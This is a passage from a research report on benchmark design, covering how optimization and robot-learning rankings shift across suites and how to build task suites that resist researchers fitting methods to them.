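All the CEC sets since 2014 shift their functions, but algorithms still rank differently on them. In *Choice of benchmark optimization problems does matter*, Piotrowski, Napiorkowski and Piotrowska (2023) ran 73 algorithms from the 1960s to 2022 on nine competitions based on the CEC sets of 2011, 2014, 2017 and 2020. One group of algorithms did best on the three older sets and another on CEC 2020, which has fewer problems and allows far more evaluations. Almost all the top algorithms on CEC 2020 were moderate to poor on the older sets, including the engineering problems of 2011. Piotrowski and colleagues used each algorithm's published settings, so some of the difference may come from tuning. They recommend repeating the comparison with the algorithms tuned separately for each set.

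In a smaller study in *IEEE Access*, Fister, Brest and colleagues (2021) compared ten leading algorithms on a decade of CEC benchmark sets. They reported a strong correlation between the rankings and the benchmarks used, with some deviations among the best algorithms.

Muzakka, Shali and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Differential Evolution via Nonlinear Population Size Reduction and Adaptive Restart*, show which algorithms change places. They compared their own algorithm, ARRDE, with six older ones, running each 51 times per problem. All seven use differential evolution, which creates a new candidate by adding the difference between two candidates to a third. The table gives the older algorithms' scores, which combine error and rank. Higher is better, and 100 is the maximum:

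| Algorithm | CEC 2017 | CEC 2020 | CEC 2011, engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| jSO | 97.5 | 59.4 | 72.6 |
| LSHADE-cnEpSin | 95.1 | 53.6 | 78.7 |
| L-SHADE | 82.4 | 60.8 | 75.1 |
| NL-SHADE-LBC | 72.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| NL-SHADE-RSP | 47.1 | 86.4 | 49.2 |
| j2020 | 43.2 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

The two algorithms ranked last on CEC 2017 are ranked first and second on CEC 2020. Kendall's τ is −0.47 between CEC 2017 and CEC 2020, 0.47 between CEC 2017 and the engineering problems, and −0.20 between CEC 2020 and the engineering problems. With only six algorithms, unrelated rankings would give a τ of −0.47 or lower about 14% of the time, so the large gaps in the scores are better evidence than the coefficients. Muzakka and colleagues chose several of the six because they had done well in a particular competition, which makes reversals more likely than among algorithms chosen at random.

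The number of evaluations allowed is one cause. CEC 2017 allows 10,000 per variable, which would be 200,000 for a problem with 20 variables, while CEC 2020 allows ten million, 50 times as many. An algorithm that keeps exploring new regions can use the extra evaluations, while one that quickly narrows its search gains less. When Muzakka and colleagues varied the limit from 500 to 10,000 evaluations per variable, the algorithms' ranking changed substantially on CEC 2020 but hardly at all on CEC 2017.

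Rankings also depend on the number of variables. NL-SHADE-RSP came third of the seven algorithms on CEC 2017's ten-variable problems but sixth on the same functions with 30, 50 or 100 variables, although the limit per variable stayed the same. The scoring rule also affects rankings. Under CEC 2020's official rule, which counts only an algorithm's best run on each problem, NL-SHADE-RSP comes first and ARRDE third, but ARRDE comes first under the score that Muzakka and colleagues designed.

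### Shifts, rotations and instances

The usual defence against centre bias is to transform each function. Sroka and Wierzchoń (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Transformation Using a Parameterized CEC 2017 Benchmark*, write the transformation as

F(x) = f(M(x − o)) + b,

where the vector o shifts the optimum, the matrix M rotates the function and the constant b, which they call the bias, raises all its values equally. (This has nothing to do with centre bias.)

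Rotating a test function makes it harder for algorithms that change one variable at a time. For example, the function (x + y)² + 100(x − y)² has a long, narrow valley running diagonally through its optimum at (0, 0). At the point (1, 1), its value is 4. The best change to x alone lowers it only to 3.96, while changing both variables together can lower it to 0. If the valley ran along one of the axes, an algorithm on the valley floor could reach the optimum by changing a single variable.

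Novák, Bezděk and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the CEC Single-Objective Competitions (2010–2024)* that rotation changed which algorithms win. A genetic algorithm won in 2011, and an algorithm based on CMA-ES, which learns the directions of such valleys, won the main contest in 2013. In 2014, the organisers rotated functions much more widely, and L-SHADE won. Its variants won the next two years. Rotation plausibly hurt algorithms that work variable by variable, but it does not by itself explain why CMA-ES lost, since CMA-ES can learn a rotation. Novák and colleagues suggest that this learning used up too many of the permitted evaluations. The entrants and functions also changed from year to year, so the effect of rotation cannot be isolated from a list of winners.

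Sroka and Wierzchoń did isolate it, but for only one algorithm, a hybrid of the Marine Predators Algorithm. They switched the constant, shift and rotation on and off in all eight combinations, on 29 functions with 10 to 100 variables. Shifting generally made the results worse, as expected, because the Marine Predators Algorithm is centre-biased. Rotation alone did not systematically worsen the results, and the constant made little difference. They ranked versions of a suite rather than algorithms, so their experiment cannot show how the CEC 2017 ranking would change without shifts. The organisers of CEC 2021 had already dropped some unshifted versions from their contest because a central optimum could favour centre-biased algorithms.

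BBOB generates many versions (instances) of each function by shifting, rotating and scaling it. According to *SELECTOR* (2022), the CEC sets of 2013 to 2017 have only one instance of each function. Fitting an algorithm to the location of one optimum would not help it on a new instance whose optimum is elsewhere.

New instances do not prevent fitting to the 24 functions themselves. *Benchmarking that Matters* (Kononova, van Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that programs that choose an algorithm for each task can choose almost perfectly on new instances of functions they were trained on, but do much worse on other functions. Some regularities also remain after the shifts. Many BBOB optima lie between −4 and 4 in every variable, while the search region runs from −5 to 5. With 20 variables, that inner region is about 1% of the total volume, so an algorithm that starts there has an advantage.

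Kononova and colleagues also object to using BBOB to name an overall winner. BBOB's designers chose its functions for the contrasts between them. For example, comparing results on a round bowl and a very stretched one shows how much stretching hurts an algorithm, even if real problems are never that stretched. An average over all 24 functions therefore does not estimate performance on any real class of problems. The average may also separate algorithms poorly. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (Mattos, Ruud and colleagues, 2021) found that most BBOB functions were hard for the algorithms tested and discriminated poorly between them.

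BBOB is still useful for exposing weak methods. *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (2024) tested a large set of algorithms inspired by animals and other metaphors and found that surprisingly many struggled to beat random sampling even on very easy problems. It also warns that relying on BBOB alone could lead to overfitting.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

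The no-free-lunch theorem seems to imply that no benchmark can find a better algorithm. It covers functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values. In the sharpened version, given by Igel and Toussaint in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all algorithms have the same average performance over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation and every function in it is equally likely. A set is closed under permutation if reassigning any function's values among the inputs always gives a function that is also in the set. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) states a further condition, that the algorithms never evaluate the same point twice.

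Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, each with equal probability. The three possible placements correspond to a set of three functions that is closed under permutation, and every order of opening the boxes finds the prize in two tries on average. If the prize is never in the third box, the set is no longer closed. Opening the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3 then takes 1.5 tries on average, and the reverse order takes 2.5.

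Igel and Toussaint show in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that closed sets are extremely rare. With three inputs and two possible values, there are eight functions, and only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of these functions are closed. With ten inputs, only 2,047 of roughly 10³⁰⁸ sets are closed. Real problems also tend to have structure that shuffling the values would destroy, such as similar values at neighbouring points. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no-free-lunch theorems do not hold except in a few extreme cases.

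Benchmarking is still useful under the theorem, but a claim that one algorithm is "better" needs to state the class of problems it covers. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) repeats the advice to be very cautious about extending a result to other classes. An algorithm can improve on one useful class without getting worse on another. ARRDE, a modified version of jSO, scored the same as jSO on CEC 2017 (99.2) and higher on both CEC 2020 (100, up from 60.9) and CEC 2022 (100, up from 66.5). Muzakka and colleagues had tuned ARRDE on CEC 2017 and CEC 2020 but not on CEC 2022, so the CEC 2022 gain is the best evidence of the three.

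### Collecting real problems

Using real problems avoids the question of whether an artificial function is realistic, but few are available. A public list of test problems and generators has 63 entries, of which Kononova and colleagues count only 15 as inspired by real-world problems. Many real problems need slow simulations and have unknown optima. About 20% of the 45 problems covered in a survey of practitioners had no known solution that satisfied all the constraints. Even the CEC 2011 engineering problems are simplified, and Muzakka and colleagues removed some of the problems' constraints.

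MIPLIB has been more successful at collecting real problems. By 2016, its 2010 benchmark set of 87 problems was becoming too easy. In *MIPLIB 2017*, Gleixner, Hendel and Gamrath (2021) took the fastest time among three commercial solvers on each problem. On the same hardware, the average of these times fell from 36.3 seconds when the set came out to 13.5 seconds in 2018. They credit better algorithms, but developers had used the same public problems throughout, so some of the gain could come from tuning the solvers to those problems.

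For the new version, a committee that included developers of nine solvers gathered 5,721 problems. Hundreds came from a free online service where people submit problems they actually want to solve. The selection then had three main steps:

1. Measure each problem's features, such as its size and structure, and how solvers perform on it.
2. Group similar problems, so that one popular type cannot dominate the collection.
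3. Use optimization software to find balanced and varied selections, from which the committee chooses.

This method produced a collection of 1,065 problems, including a benchmark set of 240. It makes the selection more transparent and guards against near-duplicates, but people still chose the features, the number of groups and the definition of a hard problem. Balancing the features also does not make the set a random sample of real use. Gleixner and colleagues warn against using average performance on the set to choose a solver for a particular application. Each of the eight solvers they ran was the fastest on at least one problem.

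### Experiments instead of contests

Hooker proposed replacing competitions between programs with controlled experiments that vary one feature of an algorithm or problem and hold the others constant. The test problems in these experiments can be deliberately unrealistic, since their purpose is to isolate a cause. A competition can show which program is faster but not why, because the programs differ in many ways at once. It also rewards skilled coding and careful tuning.

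One example concerns the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every formula in a list true. Many programs repeatedly pick a variable and try both values, and their speed depends heavily on the rule for picking the variable. Hooker and a colleague tested two explanations of why some rules work better, using plain programs that differed only in the rule. The first was that good rules lead to subproblems that are more likely to have a solution, and the experiments refuted its predictions. The second was that good rules simplify the subproblems as much as possible, and its predictions fitted the results. The programs would have lost a contest because they were slower than the best published ones, but a contest could not have explained why some rules work better.

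Controlled experiments have a similar problem with realism. Random satisfiability problems are usually hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is near a critical value, but practical problems with the same ratio vary widely in difficulty. Experimenters have to guess which features matter. People who need a solver right away also still want to know which is fastest. Hooker accepted benchmarks for finished products and objected only to their use in research.

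Practice has changed only partly. Kůdela's shift test and the eight versions of CEC 2017 are controlled experiments of the kind Hooker wanted, and BBOB's contrasting functions serve the same purpose. MIPLIB's designers cite Hooker's idea of making the choice of problems part of the experiment. But CEC still holds contests, and Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the empirical study of algorithms had not matured significantly in 25 years. They also credit competitions with encouraging new ideas, a benefit Hooker largely leaves out of his argument.

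### What carries over to reward and imitation learning

Centre bias closely resembles termination bias. A pull toward zero helps an optimizer when the optimum is at zero, just as an always-positive reward helps when longer episodes score higher. Algorithms can exploit LIBERO's nearly fixed object positions in a similar way. In all three cases, changing the suspected regularity shows whether an algorithm relies on it.

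Such checks take much less work in optimization. Kůdela's entire experiment took at most 46,800 runs on functions that a computer evaluates almost instantly. In imitation learning, each run can require training and testing a new policy, and a changed task may also need new demonstrations.

Results on robot tasks are also harder to interpret than results on test functions. Shifting x² leaves its shape and lowest value unchanged, so a larger error indicates a weakness in the algorithm. Moving an object can make a robot task harder or even impossible, so the success rate may drop for reasons unrelated to the policy.

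## Criteria for a suite that resists adaptation

A robot suite is hard to repair once researchers have started to fit their methods to it, so its designers need to plan for adaptation. Some criteria for such a suite are published advice, and others are inferences from how earlier rankings failed.

### Choosing the tasks

A suite's designers should describe the population of tasks it represents precisely enough for another team to draw new tasks from it. Otherwise the choice of suite can decide the result. *SELECTOR* compared three optimization algorithms on five established suites. Particle swarm optimization was significantly better than the other two algorithms on two suites, differential evolution was better on another, and the remaining two suites showed no significant differences.

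*SELECTOR* addresses this by measuring features of all 222 problems in the five suites and drawing varied sets from them. Results were then fairly consistent across sets. With one selection method, 25 of 30 sets showed a significant difference between particle swarm optimization and CMA-ES. But the sets overlapped and came from one pool, so results on new problems might agree less. A stricter check is for a second team to build tasks from the written description and see whether the algorithms rank the same way. This takes the second team time, partly because they must confirm that each task is possible. The advice to draw varied sets was published for optimization, and extending it to robot tasks is an inference.

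The number of tasks a suite needs depends on how close the algorithms are. If A's lead over B has a mean of δ and a standard deviation of σ across the population, and the average lead follows a normal distribution, A leads on 95% of random suites when

number of tasks ≥ (1.645 × σ / δ)².

With a σ of 0.2, this is 44 tasks for a lead of 0.05 and 271 for a lead of 0.02. To check a finished suite, designers can repeatedly split its tasks into two halves and compare the rankings from each pair. The halves share no tasks, and the check requires no new training. *RoboColosseum* applies the same check to its test sites. The halves put about 85% of policy pairs in the same order on two of its robots, but only 59% on a cheap arm called SO-101, so the SO-101 ranking deserves little trust.

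For reward learning, every task needs a control agent trained with zero reward, because agents can do well on some datasets without a useful reward. Shin and colleagues published this test with a threshold of a 20% loss in performance. Adding the control to a comparison of nine methods increases training compute by about 11%.

Some tasks should come in pairs that reverse any accidental advantage, as Freire and colleagues' EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− do in DERAIL. Designers can check a pair with a program with a known bias, such as one that rewards the agent equally at every step. The program should succeed on one task and fail on the other. Papers need to report the two scores separately. Pairing can double the number of tasks, and it works only for advantages that somebody suspects. The recommendation to use such pairs throughout a suite is this report's inference.

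Each task should also have demonstrations from several expert sources, including people, so that source and task do not change together as they mostly do in JumpStart's data. Ranking the algorithms separately for each source, on the same tasks and with equal numbers of demonstrations, would check whether the ranking depends on the source. The main burden is the time people spend giving demonstrations. For *RoboColosseum*, operators recorded 100 demonstrations by remote control for each of 20 tasks, or 2,000 in all. This criterion is an inference from the reversals in RoboMimic and on the door-opening task.

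### Running and retiring the suite

Every algorithm should get the same number of tuning trials, on development tasks that do not count toward the ranking. D4RL's designers set aside tasks for tuning, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave every algorithm 20 trials. The recommendation to combine the two practices is this report's inference. Organisers can check that teams keep to the trial limit by running the submitted training code themselves. Tuning ten algorithms with 25 trials each on 20 development tasks takes 5,000 training runs. Giving every algorithm the same data does not ensure equal tuning. In *RoboColosseum*, all policies learned from the same demonstrations, but each followed its developers' own training recipe.

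Organisers should keep some test tasks hidden and replace them regularly. Longjohn and colleagues recommend private test sets and "living" datasets, whose curators keep adding examples and removing outdated or faulty ones. Organisers should also limit feedback, for example by reporting only clear improvements in one overall score, as the Ladder does, and withholding the score on each task. To check for leaks, they could submit hundreds of random variants of one algorithm, combine those that score well and test the result on unused tasks. This check is an inference from the published attacks on leaderboards. Hidden tasks require a lot of computation, since organisers have to train every submission on them.

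A published ranking should give each algorithm a range of plausible ranks. Longjohn and colleagues advise repositories to report uncertainty next to every score. For ranks, organisers can draw thousands of random samples of the suite's tasks, with repeats allowed, and rank the algorithms on each, which takes almost no computation. An algorithm that places between second and sixth in 95% of the samples has an uncertain rank. Organisers should also state the conditions that have changed rankings before, such as the execution horizon and the rule for ending an episode. Another laboratory can check that the list of conditions is complete by trying to reproduce one entry in the ranking.

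Measuring adaptation requires a sibling suite, which organisers draw from the same population as the original after researchers have published their methods. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, and extending the approach to imitation learning is an inference from their work. Organisers can check the sibling by testing whether older methods, which nobody could have fitted to either suite, rank similarly on both. If a program can generate the tasks and demonstrations, a sibling takes little work beyond the new training runs. If people have to provide the demonstrations, it takes nearly as much work as the original.

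A suite also needs a rule for when to retire it. Longjohn and colleagues recommend a standard report that explains why a dataset's creators withdrew it and what users should do next. They mainly have faulty datasets in mind, so applying their advice to suites that no longer separate algorithms is an inference. For example, organisers could rerun the ten best algorithms each year with new seeds and retire the suite when τ between the two runs falls below 0.5. LIBERO, where most new policies succeed in nearly every test, would be a candidate for retirement. The yearly run adds work, and replacing a suite breaks the record of scores. Running a few old algorithms on the replacement would link the old scores to the new ones.

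### A small suite with a hidden half

Suppose a team wants to rank imitation learning algorithms for a simulated arm that moves an object to a target. For each task, a program samples the object's shape, weight and position, the target, and the time limit from published ranges. Half of the tasks reward the arm for finishing early, and the other half reward it for holding the object at the target until time runs out. A planner attempts every task, and the program discards those the planner cannot solve.

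The team keeps 100 tasks. It uses 20 for development and randomly splits the rest into 40 public and 40 hidden tasks. Every task comes with 25 demonstrations from the planner and 25 from people. At one minute each, the 2,500 human demonstrations take about 42 hours. With eight algorithms, two expert sources and five seeds, the test needs 6,400 training runs. Tuning needs 8,000 more if each algorithm gets 25 trials on every development task with each source. As a control for adversarial methods, the team also trains an agent that learns nothing from the demonstrations because the discriminator's output is fixed at 0.5.

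Before releasing the suite, the team records how existing algorithms score on both halves. Suppose they average 0.62 on the public tasks and 0.58 on the hidden ones, which happen to be slightly harder. Three years later, a method whose developers worked on the public half scores 0.80 and 0.69. Its lead over the older algorithms is

public half: 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18

hidden half: 0.69 − 0.58 = 0.11.

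The best estimate is that 0.11 of the improvement carries over to new tasks and 0.07 comes from adaptation. The new method drops by 0.11 between the halves, but that figure overstates adaptation because the older algorithms also drop by 0.04.

Chance could also explain the 0.07. If the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 0.2 × √(1/40 + 1/40), or 0.045. The 0.07 is then 1.6 standard errors from zero. With 200 tasks in each half, the standard error would be 0.02, and a difference of 0.07 would be convincing. Adding more new methods would help less, because similar methods tend to gain on the same tasks.

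A gap between the two rankings is also ambiguous. Suppose eight recent algorithms are in the same order on both halves for only 19 of their 28 pairs, a τ of 0.36. They may have adapted to the public tasks, or they may be nearly tied. The team can draw 40 fresh tasks from the same program and compare all three rankings:

| τ between hidden and fresh tasks | τ between public and fresh tasks | Likely reading |
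|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Recent methods have adapted to the public tasks |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | The algorithms are nearly tied, or 40 tasks are too few |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | The hidden tasks have leaked or contain a fault |

To catch a trick that works on everything the program generates, another team would have to write its own program from the same description.

### Blind trials on real robots

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators invent tasks during the evaluation instead of using a fixed set. Seven institutions compare policies on one type of robot arm. For each comparison, a server picks two policies at random. An evaluator, who does not know which they are, arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then names the better one, explains the choice and scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100.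 Developers can hardly fit a policy to these tasks in advance, because the tasks do not exist until the evaluation.

The network compared seven policies, two at a time, in 612 blind trials. To get a reference ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 runs in total. The ranking from the blind trials was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy, and it was already good after about 100 comparisons. But the reference uses the same tasks and some of the same runs as the blind trials, which gives them an advantage over the conventional test, so a reference based on new tasks would be fairer.

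Because evaluators choose tasks freely, the tasks do not come from a stated population, and the ranking depends on what evaluators like to try. Evaluators also do not change one condition at a time, which makes it hard to learn why a policy fails. Atreya and colleagues have not tested the system against dishonest evaluators, and they warn that developers could eventually over-optimise for its scores.

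*RoboColosseum* uses similar blind trials on a larger scale, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites in 41 days. It also has a fixed-task track, in which five policies train on the same 100 demonstrations per task. For the three types of robot that appear in both tracks, τ between the two rankings is −0.2, −0.4 and 0.2. The tracks differ in tasks, scoring and starting models, and five policies is a small sample. Still, the blind trials did little to predict which policy would do best after further training.

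The fixed-task rankings also disagree from robot to robot. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 to 1, is 0.24 across the four robots. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, though *RoboColosseum* calls the result weak agreement. Part of the disagreement comes from a humanoid robot on which no policy completed any task. Without the humanoid, W calculated from the published scores is 0.51, while three unrelated rankings would average 0.33.

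### The BASALT competitions

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) announced a Minecraft contest whose tasks deliberately have no reward function. The four tasks were to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, build an animal pen and build a village house. Teams could use any kind of human feedback. Judges watched pairs of videos and picked the agent that did better, and the organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players.

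The first contest shows that a small sample can produce a misleading ranking. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the final ranking was completely different from the public leaderboard. The leaderboard had too few evaluations to be reliable, so this difference is not evidence of adaptation. The top three teams had average normalised scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the organisers think a second evaluation might have reordered them. The winner, KAIROS, scored 2.81 on the waterfall task and would have come fourth without it.

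The organisers also retrained the leading entries from the submitted code, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback. The new agents behaved much like the originals, which is good evidence that the entries were reproducible.

The 2022 contest used the same four tasks. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,049 valid judgements from 65 people. The team GoUp won, and would still have won with any one task left out. Its entry combined learned components with hand-written scripts, including fixed action sequences for building a house's pillars, walls and doors. The rules allowed this, but such scripts would be little use on an unfamiliar task. Two of the three teams that won separate prizes for their research came ninth and eleventh of the 11 teams in the published table. A hidden fifth task would have shown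 how much each entry depended on knowing the tasks in advance.

TrueSkill ratings depend on who takes part, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. In 2022 the organisers added two skilled people and a random agent to the comparison. The people averaged 2.43 and 2.17, GoUp 0.73 and the random agent −1.35. Fixed reference entries like these would help keep a suite's scores interpretable when its tasks are replaced.

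### Secrecy, learnable generators and cost

Hidden tasks make results harder to reproduce. *AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022) describes this dilemma for AutoML programs, which choose and tune machine learning methods automatically. Its benchmark has 104 public tasks, and many developers improve their programs on the same datasets. Collecting new datasets would take prohibitive effort, and once those were published, developers could improve their programs on them too. But if the datasets stayed private, independent researchers could not fully reproduce the results.

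The program Auto-sklearn 2 shows why public data is a problem. It starts from settings its developers derived from hundreds of datasets, probably including many in the benchmark. Gijsbers and colleagues could not remove the influence of individual datasets, so they left the program out of their main ranking.

A reasonable compromise is for organisers to publish each batch of hidden tasks, with the recordings and training logs, when they replace it. Researchers could then reproduce old rankings, though not the current one. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Users were able to report the stray text in LIBERO-Plus because the suite was public, and a similar fault in hidden tasks could last much longer. Organisers could reduce this risk by publishing the program that generates the tasks and keeping only its random seeds secret.

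With a public generator, however, developers can practise on as many tasks as they like and learn its regularities. This is a problem, as it was with BBOB's random instances, if readers take the ranking as evidence about other tasks, but it is harmless if users face the same population of tasks, because doing well on those is then the goal. Organisers could leave one type of object or goal out of the public version and check how the ranking changes, which would show how much it depends on familiar types.

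Organisers also need a rule for scoring failed runs. Gijsbers and colleagues describe an AutoML contest that ranked entries on new datasets and disguised public ones. Most entries failed on at least some datasets, for reasons such as running out of memory. The researchers' own benchmark gives a failed run the score of a program that always makes the same simple prediction. A robot suite could use the score of a random policy instead.

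The hardest objection to answer is the labor, time and money that evaluation requires. *RoboColosseum* employs up to 30 full-time robot operators. The first BASALT contest needed thousands of human comparisons, and Shah and colleagues recommend allowing three months for evaluation. Better sampling can reduce the work. When *RoboColosseum* chose the most uncertain pairs of policies to compare next, it reached about 90% agreement with its full ranking after 400 to 500 trials, instead of about 1,000 with random pairs. Laboratories could also share the work, as in RoboArena's credit system, where a team earns one comparison for its own policy for each comparison it runs for others. A small simulated suite could save money by running its hidden tests only once or twice a year, which would also limit feedback.

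### Four existing suites

DERAIL, Minari, LIBERO-Plus and RewardBench 2 each meet some of the criteria:

| Criterion | DERAIL | Minari | LIBERO-Plus | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new tasks | Adjustable sizes and random instances | New datasets in a common format | Software that generates variants | New prompts |
| Number of tasks | 10 | 338 datasets, many of them related | 10,030 variants of 40 tasks | 1,865 prompts |
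| Control for an uninformative reward | Random policy only | Cloning among the baselines | Not relevant; one test left the instruction blank | Chance level of 25% |
| Tasks that reverse an advantage | Yes, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Not by design | Partly; some tasks share a scene but have different goals | Not by design |
| Sources of demonstrations or judgements | Computed or scripted experts | Agents, planners, scripts and people | People in the original LIBERO data | Programs, language models and people |
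| Tuning in the first comparison | None; mostly default settings | Settings not retuned for the new data | Finished models with different training | Finished models with different training |
| Hidden test tasks | No | No | No | No |
| Reported uncertainty | Intervals for scores from 15 seeds | Three seeds | Procedures differ between papers | Mainly scores by domain |
| Fresh sibling | New random instances are possible | New recordings of D4RL's tasks | Changed versions of LIBERO's tasks | A harder successor to RewardBench |

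Because the LIBERO-Plus variants come from only 40 original tasks, they provide much less evidence about unfamiliar tasks than 10,030 independent ones would.

Each suite could meet more of the criteria without being rebuilt. Minari could publish zero-reward scores for its existing datasets. LIBERO-Plus could generate new variants, check that they are solvable and keep them hidden. RewardBench 2 could hold back a fresh set of prompts from the same sources to measure adaptation.
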